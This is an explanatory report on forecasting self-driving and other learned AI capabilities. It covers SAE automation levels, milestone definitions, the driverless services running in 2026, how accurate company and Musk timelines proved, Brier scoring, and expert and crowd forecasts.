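# Forecasting when self-driving and other learned AI capabilities will arrive

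## What does a date for self-driving actually predict?

A self-driving car uses software, cameras and other sensors to do driving that a person would otherwise do. Google started an experimental project to build one in 2009, and the project later became the company Waymo. Waymo now sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, and a handful of rivals run similar services in the United States, China and the Gulf. Carmakers, engineers, academics and online forecasting communities have been predicting when such cars would arrive for well over a decade, and most of the predicted dates have passed. Forecasts about other abilities that computers learn, such as mathematics and language, have often been wrong in the other direction, with the abilities arriving years earlier than predicted.

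To check a forecast, we need to know which event the forecaster meant. A milestone is a stated event of this kind, such as the first paid ride with nobody at the wheel. "Self-driving cars by 2020" doesn't state a milestone, because people use "self-driving" for systems that differ enormously in what the person on board has to do. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) lists "self-driving" as a deprecated term, along with "autonomous" and "robotic".

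### Who is driving, and where

The replacement vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the American edition of the same standard, defines six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature with both, but the person must still watch the road and is still the driver. At Level 3 the software does all the driving in certain conditions, while somebody in the driver's seat stays ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 the software also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and summoning help, so nobody needs to be ready to take over. Level 5 removes the limits on place and conditions. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language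 guide to the levels, describes it as *You're not driving, and you can reach any destination*.

The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 matters a great deal for forecasting, because everything below it is driver assistance. Barbara Wendling, the chair of the standard's committee, called it a "very bright line" in an interview with SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), and rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus". A level describes the feature in use at a given moment rather than the car, and it depends on the role the designers gave the human, not on how well the system performs. A Level 2 system that crosses a city without a mistake is still Level 2, because its maker still expects the driver to catch mistakes.

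Driverless operation is a stronger condition than Level 3. SAE International (2021) defines it as driving on the road with no one in the car who is a driver or on standby to take over. This allows an employee in a following car to be in charge, so a forecast needs a slightly stricter definition: driving on public roads with no human in the car, or following it, who is responsible for taking over. Remote staff complicate the classification further. Wendling considers a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. She counts the car as Level 3 if a remote employee steers it around the obstacle with a joystick, but still as Level 4 if the employee only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

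A Level 4 label means little without the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours the system was designed for. A shuttle on a closed campus can be Level 4, and so can a taxi covering most of Los Angeles. Reviewers sometimes overlook these limits. T3's *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered* called Tesla's two-seat Cybercab the first Level 5 vehicle open to the public because it has no steering wheel, but also noted that the cars are "ring-fenced". That restriction means the Cybercab is not Level 5, even though no passenger can take over.

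The area of service can also shrink. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered a construction zone and one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them but continued service on city streets. A forecast of "driverless taxis on California freeways by 2026" was therefore true in January but no longer true by December.

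### A ladder of milestones

Most arguments about whether a self-driving forecast came true turn out to be arguments about which of five milestones it meant.

1. A demonstration: a car completes a route without help, often with an engineer on board in case.
2. A driverless pilot: driverless operation on public roads, for staff, invited riders or a public that rides free.
3. A paid public service: anyone in the area can hail a driverless car and pay for the ride.
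4. Service at scale: many cities or many thousands of cars, with the threshold left to the forecaster.
5. Driving anywhere: a car that can go wherever a competent human driver could, which is Level 5.

California's rules make some of the same distinctions. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) lists the state's four permit programmes: drivered pilot, driverless pilot, drivered deployment and driverless deployment.

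Whether a forecast was right can depend on which milestone it meant. Suppose somebody had forecast Zoox robotaxis in Las Vegas in 2025. Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, opened driverless rides to the public there that year, so the forecast was right if it meant a pilot. If it meant a paid service, it was a year too early, because Zoox began charging only in August 2026, after almost a year of free rides, according to Infobae's *Uber permite pedir robotaxis de Amazon en Las Vegas sin costo extra* (2026). If it meant service at scale, it is still wrong. La Nación's *Llegan a las calles autos sin asiento para el conductor* reports that the whole Zoox fleet is about 100 vehicles. Driving anywhere is even further off, since the Las Vegas cars keep to the main hotel avenue, downtown, the arts district and the airport.

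Zoox's move from free to paid rides also depended on more than how well its cars drove. The cars have no steering wheel, so the company needed a federal exemption before it could charge. It got one at the end of July 2026, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). A predicted date for a paid service is therefore partly a forecast about regulators, and money and factories also affect when a service can reach scale.

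People disagree even about past dates for the same reason. La Nación dates Waymo's commercial driverless rides to 2018, while the more usual date is 2020. Waymo launched a commercial service in 2018, but with human safety drivers in the cars. It opened rides without a human driver to the general public in 2020. A forecast can therefore appear to be off by two years only because of which launch is counted.

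### Who runs driverless services in December 2026

Waymo is well ahead in the United States. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) counted 15 cities in November. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, gave the same figure in early December, along with more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Reports from 2026 place its cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Denver, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Austin, Atlanta, Nashville, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Waymo's own count is 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The counts probably differ because they define a single place differently, but a forecast of "at least 14 by the end of 2026" would be correct only by the count of 15.

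It is harder to say when Tesla's service became driverless. It started in Austin in June 2025 with a safety operator in each car. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, also relaying TechCrunch, says that Tesla removed the operators in January 2026 and has since opened limited services in Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, Miami and Orlando. But in August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still described a fully unsupervised Austin fleet as new, and as likely rather than certain. Both accounts could be right if Tesla removed the operators from only some cars at first. Tesla has more than 400 registered vehicles in Austin, but UA.News gives only 24 for Fort Worth and five for Miami. Tesla did not disclose whether its cars in San Antonio, its newest city, would carry operators.

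The Cybercab has carried the public in parts of Austin since September and in Dallas since November 19, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, human drivers operate Tesla's ride-hailing cars because the company lacks California's permits for driverless passenger service. The number of "Tesla robotaxi cities" therefore depends on whether the Bay Area is counted.

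Zoox serves the public in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, though in the autumn it was still waiting for state approval to charge for rides in San Francisco. In mid-November, Infobae reported that Zoox planned to start commercial service in Los Angeles before the end of the year. Within days, the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) reported that rides had started in Santa Monica, but only for employees and their friends and families, and that a public waiting list would open in 2027.

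The largest Chinese operator is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes rides with an empty driver's seat as commonplace in a demonstration zone in Beijing's Yizhuang district, where Baidu and its competitor Pony.ai both operate. Apollo Go also runs fully driverless cars in Dubai, and Leggett (2026), in *Uber launches Baidu's fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai*, reports that riders have been able to hail them through Uber since August. The carmaker XPeng, which launched its robotaxi in the southern city of Guangzhou, now also carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its chief executive called this a step toward fully driverless operation, so it may not yet meet the strict definition. No company in any country offers a car that can drive itself everywhere,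 and an analyst quoted in Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* notes that driverless taxi services still keep to designated areas.

### Skills that come from training

Self-driving software depends heavily on learned capabilities, which are skills a computer system gains from training on data or practice, without a programmer writing out each step. In basic cruise control, by contrast, an engineer writes a rule that compares the car's speed with the speed the driver has set and adjusts the throttle to reduce the difference. Anyone can read that rule and work out what the car will do.

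Learned capabilities usually come from neural networks, which are programs containing a very large number of adjustable values. To train one to drive, engineers can feed it recorded video of a road, compare its output with what the human driver did at that moment, adjust the values slightly to bring the output closer, and repeat this across an immense number of recordings. Tesla uses an "end-to-end" network trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. In an end-to-end system, a single trained network turns camera images into driving commands, without separate hand-written stages. Many driving systems, however, mix trained and hand-written parts. Systems can also practise in simulation. Baidu says its new simulator can produce up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, which it equates to about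 three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver.

To set a date for programmed functions, a manager can list what the product must do, check what already works and estimate how long the rest will take. There is no such list for a learned skill. Engineers can measure how often the system fails, but they do not know in advance how much more data or training it will need to reach an acceptable failure rate, or which unusual situations it will still get wrong. Repairs are also uncertain, because there may be no single faulty line of code to correct.

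Waymo's trouble with construction zones illustrates some of the difficulty. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company paused freeway service in May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds the regulator's complaint that the November incidents came after corrective measures. Public accounts show that a company can believe it has fixed a driving problem and learn otherwise only from more driving, though they do not establish whether a trained component was at fault.

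### One year or a spread of years

Even when the milestone is clearly defined, a year given alone is ambiguous. It might be the forecaster's most likely year, the year by which the chances are even, the earliest year that seems possible, or a target meant to hurry engineers. These can differ by years. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to next year, 15% to each of the two years after that, and 40% to some later time or never. Next year is the most likely single year, even though there is a 70% chance that the milestone won't be reached then. The chance that it has been reached doesn't pass 50% until the third year.

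A probability distribution over dates removes the ambiguity of a single date by assigning a probability to each year, and it also shows how unsure the forecaster is. Two people can both give even odds that self-driving will arrive by 2030, while one puts nearly all the probability between 2029 and 2031 and the other allows a fair chance that it arrives as late as 2045. If it arrives in 2035, that should count seriously against only the first person's forecast.

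Distributions can also be scored against what happens. The Brier score is the average, over a set of questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. For example, an invented forecaster at the start of 2025 predicts when Zoox will first charge for rides in Las Vegas. She gives 20% to 2025, 40% to 2026, 20% to 2027 and 20% to later or never. Her distribution implies three yes-or-no forecasts: a 20% chance that charging starts by the end of 2025, 60% by the end of 2026 and 80% by the end of 2027. Zoox started charging in August 2026, which settles all three.

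| Will Zoox charge by the end of... | Her probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2026 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2027 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |

Her Brier score is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.08. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. Someone who was certain of 2025 would have given probabilities of 1, 1 and 1. Their squared gaps would be 1, 0 and 0, for a score of about 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

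However, a company that flatly announced 2026 would have scored a perfect 0, and that could easily have been luck. The three questions concern a single event, so their answers are linked and they amount to much less than three independent tests. Brier scores start to separate skill from luck only over many unrelated questions. They also require probabilities, which companies rarely attach to their launch dates. Scoring a bare date as a certainty is harsh on a company that meant it as a target. A fairer measure is how many years too early or too late the date was, for a milestone fixed beforehand.

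## How accurate were the dates that companies gave for self-driving?

Most of the dates were wrong by years, and almost all were too early. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reprints 20 forecasts that senior executives made around 2017. Eighteen of them named 2025 or an earlier year. By his grading, none of those 18 had come true by January 2026.

Brooks picked these forecasts to show how strong the hype was, so their success rate of zero out of 18 does not fairly represent company forecasts in general. He also grades strictly. He does not count a taxi as driverless if it calls a remote employee for advice, although the chair of the SAE committee would put such a car at Level 4.

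### What the companies promised

In September 2012, California's governor signed a bill at Google's headquarters that let companies test self-driving cars on public roads. At the signing, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years before people could experience the technology. He also predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade. The Mountain View Voice (2012) reported that he expected employees to try the cars within a year and the general public "several years after that". Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, met the ten-year prediction about two years early, though only in one small part of the country. It missed the five-year prediction by about three years, if "experience" means a ride with no driver.

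Ford was more exact in its August 2016 press release, saying it intended to have a high-volume Level 4 vehicle in commercial operation for ride sharing in 2021. The car would have no steering wheel or pedals, and sales to consumers would come later (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Because Ford named a level of automation, a use and a year, the forecast's accuracy can be judged with little dispute.

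General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it planned to launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). GM's president, Dan Ammann, attached a condition that headlines tended to omit. SupplyChainBrain quotes him as saying GM would be ready for large-scale deployment in 2019 "if we continue on the current rate of change". Strictly speaking, if the rate of change slowed, missing the date would not make his forecast wrong.

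The table adds forecasts by BMW and Volvo, and three that Gizmodo Australia checked in 2021, by Lyft, Baidu and Honda.

| Company and date | What it said would happen | Target | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sept 2012 | People outside the company can experience a self-driving car | 2017 | No driverless rides for the general public until 2020 |
| Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | None on sale |
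| BMW, May 2016 | A self-driving electric car, the iNext | 2021 | The car went on sale as the iX, with driver assistance only |
| Volvo, July 2016 | A car that drives itself on highways (an "ambition") | 2021 | None on sale |
| Ford, Aug 2016 | High-volume Level 4 cars carrying paying riders | 2021 | No such service |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides take place in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Nowhere near |
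| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | On sale in March 2021 |
| GM, Nov 2017 | Robotaxi fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | No launch |
| Waymo, late 2017 | A commercial driverless service near Phoenix | "Next few months" | Commercial rides in 2018 with safety drivers, public driverless rides in 2020 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | None |
| Waymo, for 2026 | Five more US cities, on top of five | 2026 | 13 to 15 in all by November, depending on the count |

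Honda's date and Waymo's last one were fairly accurate. Honda forecast a modest milestone, Level 3, and reached it about three months late. Waymo forecast the expansion of a service it already ran. The other companies mostly forecast a paid service, or a product at scale, before anyone had offered the public a driverless ride.

An average delay can't be given for all these forecasts because several of the predicted events never happened, and averaging only the forecasts that eventually came true would leave out the worst failures. Ford's robotaxi is almost five years late and still has not launched. GM's subsidiary Cruise did eventually run a regular service in downtown San Francisco, but GM suspended it in late 2023, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian, and ended it in December 2024.

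The companies were also wrong mainly about their own progress. A 2016 forecast that at least one company would offer the public driverless rides somewhere in the United States by the end of 2020 would have been correct. It was much harder to predict which company would do so and how few places it would serve.

### Elon Musk's series

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has predicted dates for self-driving more often and over a longer period than any other executive, so his predictions show how one person's forecasts change.

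One of Elon Musk's most specific forecasts was that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching it, even to charge it. He made the forecast in October 2016 and repeated it in a TED talk in April 2017. On an earnings call in February 2018 he said it would take three months, or six at most, and in May 2019 he moved the date to the end of that year. According to a reader's comment reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered*, the trip seems to have happened nine years after the first announcement, though people did the charging.

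At Autonomy Day, a Tesla investor event in April 2019, Elon Musk said he was "very confident" of robotaxis in 2020 and that "for sure" there would be over a million of them, according to Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He was counting on a software update to turn customers' cars into taxis. Tesla's robotaxi service opened in June 2025 with about ten cars. In May 2025, Musk forecast "hundreds of thousands, if not over a million" fully autonomous Teslas on American roads by the end of 2026, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk Vows Hundreds of Thousands of Self-Driving Teslas by 2026*. With less than a month left in 2026, Tesla has a few hundred robotaxis.

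The next table shows how far away Musk said the goal was each time he spoke. Where he gave a year or a quarter, the deadline is the end of that period, the reading most favorable to him. One entry is from Ashok Elluswamy, who runs AI at Tesla.

| Date and occasion | What would be possible | Deadline | Years left | One block per half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | Fall asleep in the car, wake at the destination | 2019–2020 | 5–6 | ■■■■■■■■■■■ |
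| June 2015, shareholder meeting | Full self-driving | June 2018 | 3.0 | ■■■■■■ |
| Dec 2015, Fortune interview | Complete autonomy | Dec 2017 | 2.0 | ■■■■ |
| April 2017, TED talk | Sleep at the wheel | April 2019 | 2.0 | ■■■■ |
| Nov 2018, Recode interview | Full self-driving | End of 2019 | 1.2 | ■■ |
| April 2019, Autonomy Day | No need to watch the road | June 2020 | 1.2 | ■■ |
| July 2020, AI conference | Basic functions of Level 5 | End of 2020 | 0.5 | ■ |
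| Jan 2021, earnings call | More reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | 0.9 | ■■ |
| Jan 2022, earnings call | Safer than a human driver | End of 2022 | 0.9 | ■■ |
| July 2023, earnings call | Better than a human driver | End of 2023 | 0.5 | ■ |
| Oct 2024, Cybercab unveiling | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | 1.2 | ■■ |
| July 2025, earnings call | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, in some areas | End of 2025 | 0.4 | ■ |
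| April 2026, earnings call | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | End of 2026 | 0.7 | ■ |
| Oct 2026, earnings call (Elluswamy) | The same, inside robotaxi zones only | June 2027 | 0.7 | ■ |
| Dec 2026, shareholder meeting | Software that works everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | 1.1 | ■■ |

The first twelve deadlines have passed, and at each of them Tesla still required its customers to supervise their cars.

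The time remaining until Musk's predicted date shrank at first. In 2014 he gave a date of 2019 or 2020, and in November 2018 he was still giving the end of 2019. He gave some earlier dates in between, but an observer in 2018 could reasonably have thought the forecast was holding steady. Since then, his predicted dates have stayed roughly half a year to a little over a year away.

The slip rate is the number of years a forecast date moves back for each calendar year that passes. A rate of 0 means the date holds, and a rate of 1 means the event never gets any closer. Between November 2018 and December 2026, a span of 8.1 years, Musk's deadline moved back 8 years, from the end of 2019 to the end of 2027, a slip rate of about 1.

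These rows don't all describe the same milestone, which limits how well they can be compared. For instance, "basic functions" is a weaker claim than letting the passenger sleep. The promises generally became narrower between 2020 and October 2026, so the slip rate probably makes Tesla's forecasts look more accurate than they were.

### The two latest dates

In April 2026 Musk postponed unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the fourth quarter of that year. He cited complex intersections, bad road markings and weather, and said Tesla would have to validate the software one area at a time (Electrek, 2026). In October Elluswamy moved the date again, to the second quarter of 2027. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, owners will be able to use it only by adding their cars to a network that Tesla manages, and only in areas where its robotaxis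 already operate. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* pointed out that Elluswamy had changed the promise as well as the date. In July 2025 Musk had offered unsupervised driving for personal use, whereas the new plan allows it only in cars that are part of Tesla's taxi fleet.

Six weeks later, at the shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk went much further and said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised system would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Minutes later, when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab, he said that Tesla had to be careful about expansion. He also said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work worldwide in 2027, and that its availability would depend on regulators (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026, *Musk*). In January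 2022, he had said he would be shocked if Tesla did not have a system safer than a human driver by the end of that year.

Musk's 99% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0001 if the software works everywhere by the end of 2027, and 0.98 if it doesn't, which is about four times as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Forecasts made at 99% should be wrong about once in a hundred times, and Musk's record on autonomy is not close to that accurate.

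The claim could be hard to grade, however, because "works" might mean driverless operation, which would require permission in every country, or only that Tesla considers the software good enough. Settling the meaning now would make it easier to hold Musk to the forecast.

### Hits, misses and how to count them

Hudson Labs (2026) compiled 151 public predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. As of July 16, 2026, it graded each on whether it came true by its own deadline. A prediction that came true late counts as a No. Other grades cover qualified or partial successes, outcomes that public data can't settle, and deadlines still in the future.

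The 47 predictions made up to January 2022 have had the most time to come due. Of these, 36 were judged wrong and 8 right, one remains unresolved, and two aren't due until around 2030. Eleven of the 47 concern autonomy or robotaxis, and only one of those was right. Musk said that Tesla would release a limited test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which needs a supervising driver, on October 20, 2020, and it did.

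The grading is harsh in places. Musk forecast that Tesla would deliver more than 500,000 vehicles in 2020. It delivered 499,550, and the forecast is graded No, the same grade as the forecast of a million robotaxis. A single delay can also count several times, because each revised deadline gets its own row. Tesla's Battery Day, an investor event, accounts for three failures.

When Musk gave the wrong date for a factory, a new model or an event, it often arrived within months of that date, or two years late at worst. The Berlin factory opened in March 2022 instead of 2021, and the Cybertruck came about two years late. Some targets, such as 1,000 solar roofs a week, were never close to being met. Of the ten failed predictions about autonomy on its list, Hudson Labs gives an eventual date for only one, a robotaxi service in some markets by 2021, which began three and a half years late with a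 safety monitor in the car. Musk made both kinds of forecast in the same years and to the same investors, so his temperament can't be the whole reason why the driving forecasts were so much worse.

Musk has had later successes too. In January 2025 he said a paid service would start in Austin in June. It did, but it didn't meet his condition, reported by Fortune, that there be no safety drivers. He also correctly forecast that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home in June 2025 and that Cybercab production would begin in April 2026, though production started very slowly. Elluswamy's October forecast that the Cybercab would reach Dallas the next month was also correct. All of these forecasts had deadlines less than six months away and concerned things Tesla had nearly ready.

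Forecasts made only months ahead could also be wrong. In July 2025 Musk expected robotaxis to be available to half the US population by the end of the year. A year later the service still operated in only a handful of cities, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Brooks notes that in October 2025 Musk promised 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but by November he promised only to double the fleet, to about 60.

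### Why were they so wrong?

Companies benefit from announcing early dates. GM presented its 2019 plan at an investor conference, where Ammann said one self-driving car might eventually bring in "several hundred thousands of dollars" over its life, compared with about $30,000 from a car sold the usual way. Ford announced its 2021 robotaxi in the same release as a plan to double its Silicon Valley team, and engineers presumably prefer joining a project close to launch. Tesla has more at stake because much of its market value depends on autonomy. Ehsan puts that value at $1.68 trillion, around 196 times the earnings that analysts expect for 2027.

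The timing of some announcements also looks convenient. In April 2024 Reuters reported that Tesla had cancelled a cheaper car, and the share price fell sharply. Within hours Musk announced a date for unveiling the robotaxi, though Tesla later postponed the unveiling by two months. Fortune (2025) called this a calculated gamble to hold up the shares, and reported that Tesla was quietly telling analysts not to count on much robotaxi volume until around 2027. This is some evidence that Tesla's private expectations differed from its public message, but the gap was not huge, since Musk was publicly giving 2026 as the year for production.

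Companies have faced few legal consequences for giving wrong dates. In September 2024, a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over Musk's timelines, accepting that his statements were corporate "puffery", or vague optimism. The investors could file again.

There is also decent evidence that the executives believed what they said. GM was extrapolating from 18 months of what it called "exponential levels of improvement". Musk also misses dates that could hardly have moved the share price, such as the month of an event or the launch of car insurance, which suggests habitual optimism more than a plan to deceive. At Autonomy Day he said, "Sometimes I'm not on time. But I get it done", which is fair for the Cybertruck but not yet for a car that lets its owner sleep. He conceded in July 2023 that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again, and in October 2024 that he tends to be "a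 little optimistic with time frames".

It is hard to tell from the public record whether companies sincerely believed their dates or were using them to sell. The two motives probably reinforced each other, since a company has little reason to correct an optimistic engineer when investors like the answer. The distinction matters less to someone deciding how far to trust a launch date, because both motives make the date too early.

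Regulation explains less of the delay than companies tend to suggest. It did hold up particular steps, such as Zoox's first paid rides, and it helps explain why Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have human drivers. But in 2015 Musk gave separate dates for the technology (2018) and for regulators' approval (2021), and the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that he missed both. Hudson Labs notes that when Tesla's robotaxis were due in 2020, the company lacked approval, but its software also still needed a human supervisor. Waymo obtained permission to run driverless taxis in California under the same rules that Tesla faces.

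Shifting definitions have made the record look better than it is. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" originally meant a car that a family could own and send anywhere, but people now use the phrase for taxis in selected cities. Tesla's claims have shifted in a similar way. Before the Austin launch, Musk described its technology as "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach. The Standard reports that by July 2026 his executives were explaining to analysts why Tesla was expanding city by city.

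### Were Waymo's forecasts better?

Waymo has built the better service. By mid-2026 Tesla had driven about 380,000 miles without a supervisor in the car, while Waymo had passed 220 million by the end of March, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's total was nearly 600 times Tesla's. But a company can build a good self-driving service and still be wrong about when it will be ready.

Google and Waymo's early forecasts were not especially good. Brin's "one hand" forecast and the date for the Phoenix service were both off by more than two years. SupplyChainBrain wrote in late 2017 that Waymo had been "vague on details" about Phoenix. A company that doesn't say how many cars it will run, or on which streets, can call almost any launch a success. Waymo and Google also gave far fewer dates than Musk did, so they had fewer chances to be publicly wrong.

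Waymo's forecast for 2026 is better evidence because it had a number and a deadline. Brooks wrote in January that Waymo was in five cities and had promised five more during the year. By the middle of the year it was serving 11, one more than promised. Waymo has also set a target of a million paid rides a week, but is at roughly half that.

One good forecast doesn't prove much about Waymo's judgment, especially since it was about expanding a service that already worked. Tesla made a comparable forecast in January 2026 that its robotaxis would reach seven more metropolitan areas by the end of June. It opened in three on time and in two about three weeks late, and it has not yet opened in the other two, Phoenix and Las Vegas.

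## Did experts, forecasting crowds and sceptics predict self-driving any better?

Experts, forecasting crowds and sceptics mostly predicted self-driving better than the companies did. The expert panels and crowds gave later dates, or attached modest probabilities to the early ones, and the sceptics were right that driverless cars would spread slowly. But driverless taxis were working in part of a city earlier than several of these forecasters expected.

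### What the experts expected

Steven Underwood, a researcher at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, finished a survey of experts in 2014 and described it in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems*. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see an anonymous summary of the group's answers before each new round. Over a year, 20 specialists in robotics, cars and transport completed three questionnaires, giving the year they expected each type of system to reach the market.

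| System | Median year | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway driving with a driver ready to take over (Level 3) | 2018 | 2017–2019 | Honda put a Level 3 car on sale in March 2021 |
| Freeway driving with no need for a standby driver (Level 4) | 2019 | 2018–2022 | Waymo taxis from November 2025 |
| City streets and freeways, within limits (Level 4) | 2025 | 2024–2028 | Waymo taxis from November 2025 |
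| Whole trips anywhere without a driver, as in a robotic taxi (Level 5) | 2030 | 2025–2035 | Driverless taxis in limited areas from 2020, but no car that goes everywhere |

The two freeway dates were about three and six years too early. The panellists had agreed closely on both, yet the actual dates fell well outside the middle half of their answers, so agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. The Delphi method may have produced some of that agreement. Across all the systems, the number of "never" answers fell from nine in the first round to one in the last. Underwood took this as a sign of growing confidence in the technology, but some doubters may have moved toward the group.

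Underwood also put the questions to more than 200 people at a symposium in San Francisco and 157 at an engineering conference in Detroit. The symposium's median forecasts were the same as the panel's or a year or two later. This only weakly confirms the panel's forecasts, because the attendees saw the panel's answers before giving their own.

The panel's later dates look more accurate. It expected Level 4 driving on both streets and freeways in 2025, the year Waymo began to offer it. However, the panel was predicting a car with someone in the driver's seat to drive it outside the permitted area, and private buyers still can't get one.

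The order of events was the bigger surprise. The panel expected freeways to come early, and Underwood sensibly explained that freeway traffic flows one way, with no intersections or pedestrians. The panel put the robotic taxi last because it treated the taxi as a car that could go anywhere. Waymo instead removed the driver first and restricted the area, so its taxis carried the public on city streets five years before they did on freeways. The 2030 forecast was ten years too late if it meant any driverless taxi, but it can't be judged yet if it meant Level 5.

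Even so, the predicted dates of 2025 and 2030 were much more accurate than the robotaxi dates of 2019 and 2021 that GM and Ford announced a few years later.

### The truck forecast

Machine-learning researchers might be expected to know more about learned skills than transport engineers do. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, 21% of those they contacted, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The survey covered many milestones, including the job of truck driver. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do that job by 2027. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia or North America put the date 10 or 11 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in Europe put it about 13 years away.

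The milestone requires that machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers, so a few driverless deliveries would not be enough. It is hard to check because it concerns what is feasible, and could be met before any haulage company bought the trucks.

The deadline is still a year away, but the forecast looks too early. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence*, apparently from 2025, reports "just a handful" of autonomous trucks in commercial fleets and projects about 25,000 in 2030. In 2025, industry leaders surveyed by the consulting firm McKinsey expected fully autonomous trucking to become viable by 2032.

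A miss would not count heavily against the researchers, who gave only a 50% chance of arrival by 2027. That date is also less precise than it looks, because Grace and colleagues averaged the answers to two forms of the question. They found that people answered differently when asked for the year in which an event reaches a given probability than when asked for its probability by a given year.

### Forecasting crowds

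Metaculus is a website where volunteers put probabilities on future events. Between 31 December 2015 and March 2016, 198 of them answered zavaindar's question, *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (2015). The community gave it a 35% chance. It resolved No in January 2018, so the community's Brier score was 0.35², or about 0.12. Elon Musk had just forecast complete autonomy within two years, and that forecast would score 1 if treated as a certainty.

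In hindsight 35% was still rather high, though one question says little about the crowd's skill.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, ran two tournaments with the Wharton business school. *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor and MacDuffie, 2017) describes the 2016 round, in which 1,530 people forecast 13 questions. Four concerned self-driving, and the crowd was too pessimistic at first on two of them. It doubted that any state would pass a law allowing autonomous vehicles, or that Tesla would release software for taking highway exits, before the end of the year. Both happened in September, but by then the crowd had changed its mind, after California's senate passed a bill and Musk announced the update.

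The next tournament ran from July 2017 to August 2018 and had nearly 1,600 forecasters. Eight of its 17 questions were about self-driving, and this time the crowd usually started out too hopeful. It gave about a 70% chance that GM would test a self-driving car in New York City by April 2018, largely because GM had said it would, but GM did not. It also gave about a 70% chance that one to three companies would hold California permits for driverless testing by July 2018, but none did. In January 2018 it was 90% sure that California would receive fewer than ten reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles in the first half of the year, but the state received 26.

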